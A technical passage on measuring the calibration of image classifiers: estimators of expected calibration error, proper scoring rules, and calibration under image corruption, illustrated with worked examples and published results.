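Suppose two neighbouring predictions both have a confidence of about 0.8. A right label has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.8. If the network is perfectly calibrated, the two labels have these possible results:

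| Result | Probability | Product of residuals | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0256 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.0512 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.0256 |
| **Expected product** | | | **0** |

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it averages out to zero. If the true accuracy were 0.7 instead, the probabilities would be 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the expected product would be 0.01, the square of the true gap of 0.1.

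The method also avoids the cancellation in the first example. If the confidences vary slightly around 0.91 and 0.99, almost every prediction has a neighbour from the same half. The two residuals in such a pair have the same mean, either 0.08 or −0.08, and their expected product is 0.0064. The square root of this is 0.08, the true error.

rankECE estimates the average squared gap, so its values are not directly comparable with ordinary ECE. On average it never exceeds the true squared error. It can be too low if the gap swings back and forth so quickly that neighbouring predictions have different gaps. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that no estimator can be accurate in every possible case, however large the test set. Some assumption about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence is unavoidable.

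In simulations and in tests of four language models that classify reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was generally closer than binned estimators to the true value, or to the best available estimate of it. The tests did not include image classifiers.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead fit a correction to a network's confidence on part of the test data, then measure how much the correction improves a score on the rest. A large improvement means the original confidence was poorly calibrated. An imperfect correction captures only part of the possible improvement, so the method underestimates calibration error on average.

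They tested this on data with known calibration errors, built from the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. When estimating the ordinary absolute gap, most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE in overall accuracy. For a two-outcome event such as "label correct", switching to equal-mass bins may therefore give much of the benefit of a more complicated estimator.

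Smooth ECE replaces bins with weighted averages in which nearby confidences count more than distant ones. Lane describes a bell-shaped weighting function that accounts for the limits of confidence at 0 and 1. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that the method sets the function's width automatically.

Smoothing also addresses a problem with the exact definition of ECE, which is that tiny changes in confidence can change the value greatly. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.6 in every label it predicts and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence changed to 0.6001 for the right labels and 0.6002 for the wrong ones, its exact ECE would jump to about 0.48, because the labels at one confidence would all be right and those at the other would all be wrong. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration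 error* (2025) cites a proof that predictions can be arbitrarily close to perfect calibration and still have an ECE of nearly one half.

Smoothing doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Roelofs and colleagues tested an older kernel method, which also averages over nearby confidences, and found that it was much more biased than the binned methods on realistic data.

### A network with the same confidence in every label

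A network can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence gives no information about which of its labels to trust. Suppose its accuracy is 80% and it always reports a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for a clear picture of a cat and an unrecognisable blur. This network would also count as well calibrated under smooth ECE.

The next table compares it with two other networks. All three label 1,000 images and get 800 right.

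| Network | First 500 images: confidence (accuracy) | Other 500 images: confidence (accuracy) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (80%) | 0.80 (80%) | 0 |
| B | 0.98 (98%) | 0.62 (62%) | 0 |
| C | 0.99 (98%) | 0.80 (62%) | 0.095 |

Someone who accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 would get 500 labels from network B, of which 10 are wrong. Network C gives the same result, although it has the highest ECE. Network A gives no labels. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let through all of A's labels, including its 200 mistakes.

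A network with constant confidence has an advantage on a limited test set, because all its predictions fall into one bin. Its ECE therefore contains less noise than that of an equally well-calibrated network whose predictions are spread over ten bins. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that other known calibration measures give constant forecasts the same advantage. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it, so a forecaster can get a better score by reporting the average instead of what they believe about each case.

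Their alternative is the averaged two-bin error (ATB). It divides the predictions at a random confidence $q$, adds up the differences between confidence and outcome on each side, and squares the two sums. The final value is the average over all values of $q$ from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{c_i<q}(c_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{c_i\ge q}(c_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

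If a forecaster reports the true probabilities, the expected square of each sum is the total variance of the outcomes on that side. Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the expected total is the same wherever the dividing line falls, and the forecaster gains nothing by putting all the predictions on one side. Constant forecasts do have an advantage in ordinary binned measures, because dividing by the number of predictions in each bin makes larger bins less noisy.

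ATB removes the incentive to hide information, but it still measures only calibration. On a large test set, networks A and B would both have an ATB close to 0.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss also depend on how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. For the event "this label is right", the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

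$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Log loss is another name for the negative log-likelihood, the penalty that temperature scaling minimises. For the same event, it is

$$\mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong label with a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier score's sum and 4.6 to log loss's. At a confidence of 0.9999, it adds almost 1 to the first sum and 9.2 to the second. The Brier score of a single label can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. Both scores also have versions that use the probabilities of all the classes.

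Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score, suppose a label has a probability $a$ of being right and the network reports a confidence $c$. The expected score is

$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and the first is smallest when $c=a$, so reporting a confidence that is too high or too low makes the expected score worse.

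The same equation separates calibration from refinement, which is how well confidence sorts labels into more and less reliable groups. Let $C$ be the confidence, $Y$ the outcome and $a(C)$ the accuracy among all labels with that confidence. The squared difference can be written as

$$(C-Y)^2=(C-a(C))^2+2(C-a(C))(a(C)-Y)+(a(C)-Y)^2$$

Among labels with the same confidence, $Y$ averages $a(C)$, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages $a(C)(1-a(C))$, which is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability $a(C)$. Averaging over all labels gives

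$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-a(C))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(C)(1-a(C))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, while ECE estimates the average absolute gap. The refinement term is small when accuracy is close to 0% or 100% at each level of confidence. It equals $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$ minus the variance of $a(C)$, where $\bar{a}$ is the network's overall accuracy and $a(C)$ is its accuracy at confidence $C$. With 80% overall accuracy, the refinement term can range from 0, when confidence perfectly separates right labels from wrong ones, to 0.16, when confidence carries no information about which labels are right.

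| Network | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.095 | 0.016 | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.43 |

Network C is poorly calibrated but still beats network A on both scores because its confidence contains useful information. Correcting network C's two confidence values would turn it into network B, while no correction based only on confidence could improve network A. Berta and colleagues explain that every proper score, including log loss, has a similar split, although the formula for the calibration term differs.

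A method that lowers ECE can make refinement worse. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) measured refinement by how often a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one. They tested ResNet-50 networks on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain, lowered the ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% but also lowered the refinement score from 94.0% to 92.1%. Another method lowered the ECE to 11.3% and raised the refinement score to 94.2%, so lowering ECE does not always make refinement worse.

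Plots of calibration error can also omit information needed to compare methods. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that histogram binning and isotonic regression were harder to compare on Smooth ECE plots than on diagrams that also showed sharpness, a measure related to refinement.

### Reasons to keep ECE

Proper scores can't replace ECE, because a network can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time but its confidence is always 0.70. Its Brier score is 0.0625 + 0.0475 = 0.11, which is better than network A's 0.16, but its ECE is 0.25, while A's is 0. Anyone who takes its confidence literally will expect six times as many mistakes as it makes.

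*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) defends ECE on the grounds that a calibration metric should measure calibration alone, while the Brier score and log loss contain only partial information about it. ECE is also easy to interpret. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence differs from accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, but a Brier score of 0.11 has no such direct meaning.

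Researchers can manage most of the problems with estimating ECE by stating the number of images and the number and type of bins. Equal-mass bins are a better default than equal-width ones, and repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins shows whether a ranking depends on the number used. Publishing the Brier score or log loss alongside the ECE helps readers notice when a network has achieved good calibration by making its confidence less informative.

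## Measuring calibration on corrupted images

Suppose a paper reports an mCE of 50 and an ECE of 2% for the same network. The mCE comes from corrupted images, but the ECE often comes from the clean test set. If so, the network's confidence may not stay within about 2 percentage points of its accuracy in fog, and checking this requires an ECE computed on foggy images.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, tested the same networks on clean ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-C at severity 5. (They are a different team from Guo and colleagues (2017), who also studied calibration.) The next table shows their results before they corrected the networks' confidence.

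| Network | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | ECE, clean (%) | ECE, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 74.44 | 21.25 | 2.53 | 12.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 19.16 | 3.65 | 13.82 |
| Swin-B | 83.17 | 40.83 | 5.05 | 12.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.12 | 41.07 | 5.62 | 8.28 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.95 | 37.82 | 6.39 | 7.69 |

On clean images, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 have the lowest ECE and the two ViT networks have the highest. On corrupted images, the order is almost exactly reversed. Someone who used ECE on clean images to choose a network for bad weather would therefore pick one of the worst calibrated of the five.

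### Averaging and pooling

The calculation on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C starts the same way as for mCE. The network labels the images in each of the 75 conditions, but the tester also records the confidence in each label. There are then two ways to get a single number:

- **Averaging:** compute the ECE of each condition separately and take the mean of the 75 values.
- **Pooling:** put the predictions from all conditions into one set of bins and compute one ECE.

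Expected calibration error can be very different when it is computed separately for each corruption rather than on all the images together. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 in every label, and is right 90% of the time under a light corruption and 70% of the time under a heavy one, with equal numbers of images. The error is 0.1 for each corruption but 0 for all the images together, because the network is right 80% of the time overall.

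| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light corruption | 0.80 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Heavy corruption | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| Average of the two ECEs | | | 0.10 |
| Pooled predictions | 0.80 | 80% | 0 |

Pooling the two conditions hides the calibration error because underconfidence in one cancels overconfidence in the other, as happens inside a wide bin.

The pooled value can never exceed the average if every condition uses the same bins and the average gives each condition a weight proportional to its number of images. To prove this, let condition $j$ have $n_j$ images, and let $n$ be the total. In bin $m$ of that condition, let $R_{j,m}$ be the number of right labels and $C_{j,m}$ the sum of the confidences. The ECE of one condition is

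$$\mathrm{ECE}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_m |R_{j,m}-C_{j,m}|$$

Multiplying by the weight $n_j/n$ cancels $n_j$, so the weighted average is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\mathrm{ECE}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m\sum_j |R_{j,m}-C_{j,m}|$$

Pooling adds up the differences within each bin before taking the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m\Big|\sum_j (R_{j,m}-C_{j,m})\Big|$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. This holds in every bin, so the pooled ECE is at most the weighted average. The two are equal only if no bin has both an overconfident condition and an underconfident one.

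Comparing the unweighted average of the per-condition ECEs with the pooled ECE requires every condition to have the same number of images and the same bin edges. Suppose all predictions fall into one bin, and a condition with 900 images has a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy while another with 100 images has no gap. The unweighted average is 0.10, but the pooled ECE is 0.18. ImageNet-C avoids this problem because all its conditions have the same number of images. Equal-mass bins can break the requirement for shared edges if the tester sets them separately for each condition.

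The average is more useful for a camera that faces one condition for a long time, such as a whole day of fog, because errors on a sunny day don't offset errors in the fog. The pooled value suits a system that receives a steady mixture of conditions and can't tell them apart, but only if the mixture resembles the benchmark's. Few places meet that requirement, because the benchmark contains equal amounts of corruptions such as frost, zoom blur and JPEG compression.

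Pooling the predictions from all conditions before computing ECE reduces sampling noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network classifies the 10,000 images of one CIFAR-10-C condition, with confidences near 0.8 spread equally over 15 narrow bins. Its expected ECE is about 1.2% from noise alone. Averaging the ECE of 75 such conditions still gives 1.2%, because noise always pushes ECE upwards. Pooling lets some of the noise cancel, but less than if each condition used different photographs, because all 75 are corrupted versions of the same 10,000.

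### No standard score

ECE has no equivalent of mCE's fixed baseline and formula, so research groups summarise it in different ways. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) averages ECE over all the shifts it considers and repeats the calculation with several numbers of bins. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) gives a separate average for each severity. Guo, Tao and colleagues use only severity 5.

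Dividing by a baseline network's ECE would not work well, because that ECE can be close to 0 by luck, whereas the baseline's error rate on corrupted images is usually large. If the baseline had an ECE of 0.5% on one corruption type, a network with 5% would get a score of 1,000 on that type and dominate the average.

A published ECE on corrupted images is hard to interpret without knowing the list of conditions, the number and type of bins, and how the results were aggregated. Separate values for each corruption and severity are more informative than any single number.

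### The 2019 study of confidence under corruption

The best-known early study is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 corruption types at five severities, or 80 conditions. They compared an ordinary network with several ways of improving its confidence:

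- **Temperature scaling**, with the temperature fitted on clean validation images.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the probabilities from many such runs.
- **Ensembles**, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting values.
- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI)**, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's internal settings instead of one value.
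- **Last-layer versions** of dropout and SVI, which are cheaper because they change only the final layer.

Ovadia and colleagues published the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted conditions instead of averaging or pooling. A quarter of the conditions have an ECE below the first quartile, and a quarter have an ECE above the third.

| Method | CIFAR-10: first quartile (%) | Median (%) | Third quartile (%) | ImageNet: first quartile (%) | Median (%) | Third quartile (%) |
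|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| SVI | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

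Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly corrupted images, and although this rose considerably with severity, it still did better than no correction on both image collections. In a test on predicting clicks on online advertisements, however, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network once the researchers had scrambled part of the data.

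Ensembles had a clear advantage under strong corruption but little or none under mild corruption. Their third-quartile calibration error on ImageNet was less than half that of temperature scaling. To check whether the advantage came only from more computing power, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The larger networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks.

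Ensembles help because separately trained networks tend to make different predictions on unfamiliar pictures. Suppose ten networks classify a picture as either "cat" or "dog", each with a confidence of 0.9. If all ten predict "cat", the ensemble's confidence is 0.9. If fog in the picture causes four of them to predict "dog" instead, the average probability of "cat" falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58.

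An ensemble's confidence on an image can never be higher than the average confidence of its members, so averaging can worsen the calibration of underconfident networks. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect on clean CIFAR-100 images. A single vision transformer adapted with a small set of extra parameters had an accuracy of 79.6% and an ECE of 1.4%. An ensemble of 16 such networks had an accuracy of 82.5%, but its ECE rose to 3.5% because it was underconfident. The advantage that ensembles had in 2019 may therefore not hold for newer networks that are already underconfident.

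### Why a temperature fitted on clean images may not carry over

A fitted temperature corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the images used to fit it, but corruption can change that gap. The next table gives two invented two-class examples, where all labels in a row have the same confidence.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
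|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident network, clean | 75% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Overconfident network, corrupted | 60% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Underconfident network, clean | 86% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Underconfident network, corrupted | 58% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

On clean images, the first network needs a temperature of about 1.8. This temperature also improves its calibration on corrupted images, but not enough, since those need a temperature of about 4.9. The second network needs a temperature of 0.61 on clean images, which raises its confidence. Its confidence on corrupted images was already slightly too high, so this temperature makes its calibration on them worse.

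Hekler and colleagues found that corrections such as temperature scaling worked well at severities 1 and 2 for the newer networks in their comparison, which were underconfident on clean pictures. The corrections became much less effective as severity increased, and under severe corruption they could leave a network worse calibrated than before. Temperature scaling and more flexible corrections also performed more alike as severity increased. The newer networks still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones.

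Calibration also depends on the type of corruption. In the CIFAR-100-C tests of *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, temperature scaling often improved on the uncorrected network, but it did much worse under severe corruption, especially Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The paper's own method had the lowest ECE at every severity among those that used no images from outside the task, though its ECE also rose with severity.

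A temperature fitted on clean images can also have almost no effect. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks on satellite images with artificial clouds. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for networks first trained on satellite data, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose ones. At an ECE of 40%, a network's confidence is nearly useless as the probability that its prediction is correct.

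Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied naturally occurring changes rather than artificial corruptions in eight classification tasks. The most robust calibration corrections were fitted with the help of a few images unrelated to the task. Newer methods designed for changed conditions did not necessarily beat simpler ones. Better calibration under changed conditions often meant worse calibration on ordinary images, and reporting only one of the two would hide this trade-off.

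### SMART: a different temperature for each picture

Guo, Tao and colleagues' method, SMART, replaces the single temperature with one that depends on the picture. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the second-highest logit from the highest. The result is the margin, which is small when two classes are close competitors.
2. Feed the margin into a tiny neural network with 49 adjustable values, which outputs a temperature.
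3. Divide all of that picture's logits by this temperature.

As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted class and mCE stay the same.

The researchers chose the margin because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. For a margin $m$, $K$ classes and a desired confidence $p$ above one half, the temperature must satisfy

$$\frac{m}{\ln\big((K-1)/S\big)} \le T \le \frac{m}{\ln(1/S)}, \qquad S=\frac{1}{p}-1$$

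If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for toad, the margin between the top two is 1.0. From that margin and the number of classes, we can tell that a confidence of 0.8 requires a temperature between 0.48 and 0.72. The exact value, calculated from all three logits, is about 0.63. The highest logit alone would not limit the temperature. With 1,000 classes and the same margin, the range widens to between 0.12 and 0.72, so the margin is a less precise guide on ImageNet.

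The next table shows ECE on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with 15 bins. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. Parameterized temperature scaling is an earlier method that also gives each image its own temperature.

| Network | No correction (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Spline (%) | Parameterized temperature scaling (%) | SMART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.82 | 1.97 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
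| DenseNet-121 | 12.57 | 1.58 | 5.18 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| Swin-B | 12.03 | 5.82 | 2.58 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.28 | 5.24 | 1.71 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.69 | 5.10 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The results differed widely between corruption types. For ViT-B/16, temperature scaling lowered the overall ECE from 8.28% to 5.24% but raised it on shot noise, speckle noise, snow, brightness, pixelation, JPEG compression, saturate and spatter. On fog, every method lowered the ECE by around 25%. SMART improved calibration on every corruption type for this network. For ResNet-50, SMART's reductions often exceeded 20%. These are probably percentage points, since relative reductions of that size would be far too small to explain the fall from 13.82% to 0.62%.

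These results do not necessarily contradict the evidence that corrections fitted on clean images transfer badly. Guo, Tao and colleagues held out 20% of the validation images for fitting, but they do not specify whether those images were clean or corrupted for the ImageNet-C tests, and the scores are inconclusive. Temperature scaling left ResNet-50 with a lower ECE on corrupted images (1.97%) than on clean ones (2.17%), which would be surprising if the temperature had been fitted on clean images. But spline calibration did about nine times worse on the corrupted images, which suggests that its curve was not fitted on them.

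Fitting on corrupted images requires labelled examples of the conditions in which the camera will be used. It would also weaken the test in the same way as training on ImageNet-C's corruptions does, although the effect would not show in the mCE.

SMART also has an advantage in this comparison because the methods are judged by ECE, and SMART fits its temperatures by minimising a smoothed version of ECE, while most other methods minimise log loss. On clean ImageNet pictures, SMART's ECE for ViT-B/16 was 3.62% when fitted with log loss and 0.48% when fitted with smoothed ECE. The same change lowered the ECE of parameterized temperature scaling from 5.69% to 0.77%. Much of SMART's gain therefore comes from what it minimises rather than from its use of the margin. In some tests on clean CIFAR-100 images, SMART lowered ECE but slightly raised log loss, and the researchers do not claim that it gives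 the best probabilities by every measure.

### Can a network predict its own calibration error?

In *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, Gopal (2021) objects to using a rise in ECE as evidence that an ensemble fails to represent its uncertainty properly. An ensemble represents several possible relationships between images and labels. If only one is correct, averaging them can produce a calibration error even when the ensemble has represented its uncertainty properly.

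Suppose the two networks in an ensemble always assign the same labels to foggy pictures, but one has a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.7. If the first network's probabilities are correct, 90% of the labels will be right, compared with 50% if the second's are correct. The ECE is 0.20 in either case, and more test images will not reduce it. The ensemble's own probabilities therefore imply an expected ECE of 0.20.

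Gopal therefore compares the measured ECE with the values that the ensemble implies, using a procedure called a posterior predictive check:

1. Pick one network from the ensemble at random.
2. Draw an artificial label for every image, using that network's probabilities.
3. Compute the ECE of the whole ensemble as if these labels were correct.
4. Repeat many times, and check whether the ECE on the real labels lies within the range of the simulated values.

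Gopal applied this check to the CIFAR-10 ensembles and dropout networks from Ovadia and colleagues' study, after recalibrating them on part of the clean test set. The next table shows how many of 19 corruption types passed at each severity. In the second row, step 1 picks a new network for every image, which treats the networks' errors on different images as unrelated.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
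|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one network for all images | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Ensemble, new network for each image | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Dropout | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |

The objection has some force up to severity 4, where the ensemble's own uncertainty could account for the ECE on at least 14 of the 19 corruption types. It fails for most types at severity 5. On shot noise, the ensemble's actual ECE was above almost all the simulated values from severity 2 up, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was larger than its own probabilities could explain.

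The test was also easy to pass. The real ECE only had to lie between the lowest and highest simulated values, so a single unusual network could be enough for a method to pass. On impulse noise at severity 5, the dropout network passed even though its ECE was higher than 98% of the simulated values. It would have failed the stricter rule Gopal used for tabular data, which accepts only the middle 95%. A method with very high uncertainty also produces a wide range of simulated values, which makes passing easier. Gopal recommends preferring methods with narrower ranges among those that pass.

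The objection does not apply to a single network with one fixed set of probabilities, and Gopal accepts ECE as a valid measure for such a network. The rise in ECE for Ovadia and colleagues' ordinary and temperature-scaled networks therefore still counts as a failure of calibration. For ensembles, the check can show that an error was foreseeable, but it doesn't make the stated confidence more accurate. In the two-network example, a vehicle could still rely on the confidence of 0.7 when only half of the labels are right.

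## How mCE and ECE relate, in arithmetic and across models

mCE and ECE can improve together or move in opposite directions. Arithmetic sets one firm limit: the ECE on a set of images is never smaller than the difference between the network's mean confidence and its accuracy on those images. If confidence rises much faster than accuracy, ECE must rise too, even though the network makes fewer mistakes.

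### One mCE, many possible ECEs

Temperature scaling can change ECE over a wide range without changing mCE. ResNet-50, for example, mislabels about 61% of the images in ImageNet-C and has an mCE of 76.7 at every temperature. As the temperature approaches 0, its confidence in each label it predicts approaches 1, and its ECE on these images approaches 0.61. At a very high temperature, its confidence approaches 0.001, the minimum with 1,000 classes, and its ECE is about 0.39 because it still labels 39% of the images correctly.

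Mean confidence changes smoothly between these extremes, so at some temperature it equals the network's accuracy. The ECE is usually much lower there, but not necessarily 0, because overconfidence in some bins can balance underconfidence in others.

### A lower bound on ECE

Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on $n$ images and $\bar{c}$ its mean confidence. If bin $m$ has $R_m$ right labels and its confidences add up to $C_m$, then

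$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_m |R_m-C_m| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\Big|\sum_m (R_m-C_m)\Big| = |a-\bar{c}|$$

The last step holds because the $R_m$ add up to the number of correct labels, $na$, and the $C_m$ add up to $n\bar{c}$. The proof works for any number of bins, whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of images. The two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign.

Corruption error and ECE are related through accuracy. For one corruption type, a network's average error is its corruption error multiplied by AlexNet's average error, so its accuracy is $1-\mathrm{CE}\times\bar{E}^{\text{AlexNet}}$. AlexNet mislabels 81.9% of the foggy images, so a network with a corruption error of 66% on fog is right about 46% of the time. If its mean confidence is 0.70, its ECE on all the foggy images together is at least $0.70-0.46=0.24$.

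Suppose a new training method lowers the network's corruption error in fog to 50, which raises accuracy to 59%, but also raises mean confidence to 0.90. The ECE is now at least 0.31, a higher minimum than before.

ECE must rise if the new difference between mean confidence and accuracy exceeds the old ECE. If the network is overconfident in every bin before and after the change, ECE rises by exactly the increase in mean confidence minus the increase in accuracy. If the network is underconfident, greater confidence lowers its ECE, and greater accuracy without greater confidence raises it.

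Two common ways of lowering corruption error can change confidence in opposite directions. Training on mixed images can leave a network underconfident, while entropy minimisation, which adapts a network by making its predictions on test images more certain, can make it overconfident.

### Two models on 1,000 corrupted images

Suppose two models label the same 1,000 corrupted images, and the confidences of each fall into two bins.

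| Model and bin | Images | Confidence | Right labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, higher confidence | 200 | 0.94 | 184 | 92% | 0.02 |
| A, lower confidence | 800 | 0.54 | 416 | 52% | 0.02 |
| B, higher confidence | 700 | 0.96 | 560 | 80% | 0.16 |
| B, lower confidence | 300 | 0.76 | 190 | 63% | 0.127 |

Model A gets 600 labels right and model B gets 750. Weighting each gap by its share of the images gives the ECE:

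$$\mathrm{ECE}_A = 0.2\times0.02+0.8\times0.02=0.02$$

$$\mathrm{ECE}_B = 0.7\times0.16+0.3\times0.127\approx0.15$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 40% | 25% |
| Mean confidence | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Corruption error, if AlexNet mislabels 80% of the images | 50 | 31 |

B's accuracy is 15 points higher than A's, but its mean confidence is 28 points higher, so its ECE is 13 points worse. Each ECE equals its lower bound because both models are overconfident in both bins.

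Suppose a vehicle acts on labels with a confidence above 0.9 and uses another sensor for the rest. With A, it acts on 200 labels, of which 16 are wrong. With B, which has the better corruption error, it acts on 700 labels, and 140 of those are wrong, almost nine times as many mistakes as with A.

### When the more accurate model is still the better choice

Someone who has to use every label should choose B, which makes 250 mistakes to A's 400. Confidence plays no part in that decision.

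B can also be better for someone who rejects some labels. Suppose the user accepts a fixed number of labels, starting with the most confident, and picks at random among labels with equal confidence. With 200 labels accepted, A makes 16 mistakes and B makes about 40. With 700 accepted, A makes about 256 and B makes 140. B is the better choice if the user accepts at least about 286 labels, or rejects no more than about 71% of the images. This comparison depends only on the order of the confidences, so B's poor calibration doesn't affect it.

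Calibration matters when the user relies on the confidence value itself to decide which labels to accept. Suppose rejecting a label costs 1 unit, perhaps the price of asking a person, and accepting a wrong one costs $c$ units. If a label has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, so accepting is cheaper than rejecting when $p$ is greater than $1-1/c$. The next table gives the total cost for 1,000 images if the user applies this rule with the stated confidence as $p$.

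| Cost of a mistake | Accept labels above | A | B | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 864 | 1,000 | 860 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 960 | 1,700 | 1,000 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, B is clearly better with or without recalibration. When the penalty is 4 units, B's overconfidence leads the user to accept all 1,000 labels, including 300 that they should have rejected. Recalibration fixes this and leaves the two models almost tied.

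When the penalty for a mistake is 10 units, recalibrating B prevents a large loss but doesn't make it better than A. B's confidences fall to 0.80 and 0.63, so no label reaches 0.9 and the user rejects them all. A still has 200 labels that are 92% accurate. Recalibration can't create such a group for B, because it changes only the confidence assigned to each group of labels.

Recalibration also leaves B's error at 25%. If there are only two classes, a temperature of about 2.3 lowers B's confidences to 0.80 and 0.62 and its ECE to less than 0.01. Finding this temperature requires labelled images with similar corruption, because a temperature fitted on clean images may not calibrate B on corrupted ones.

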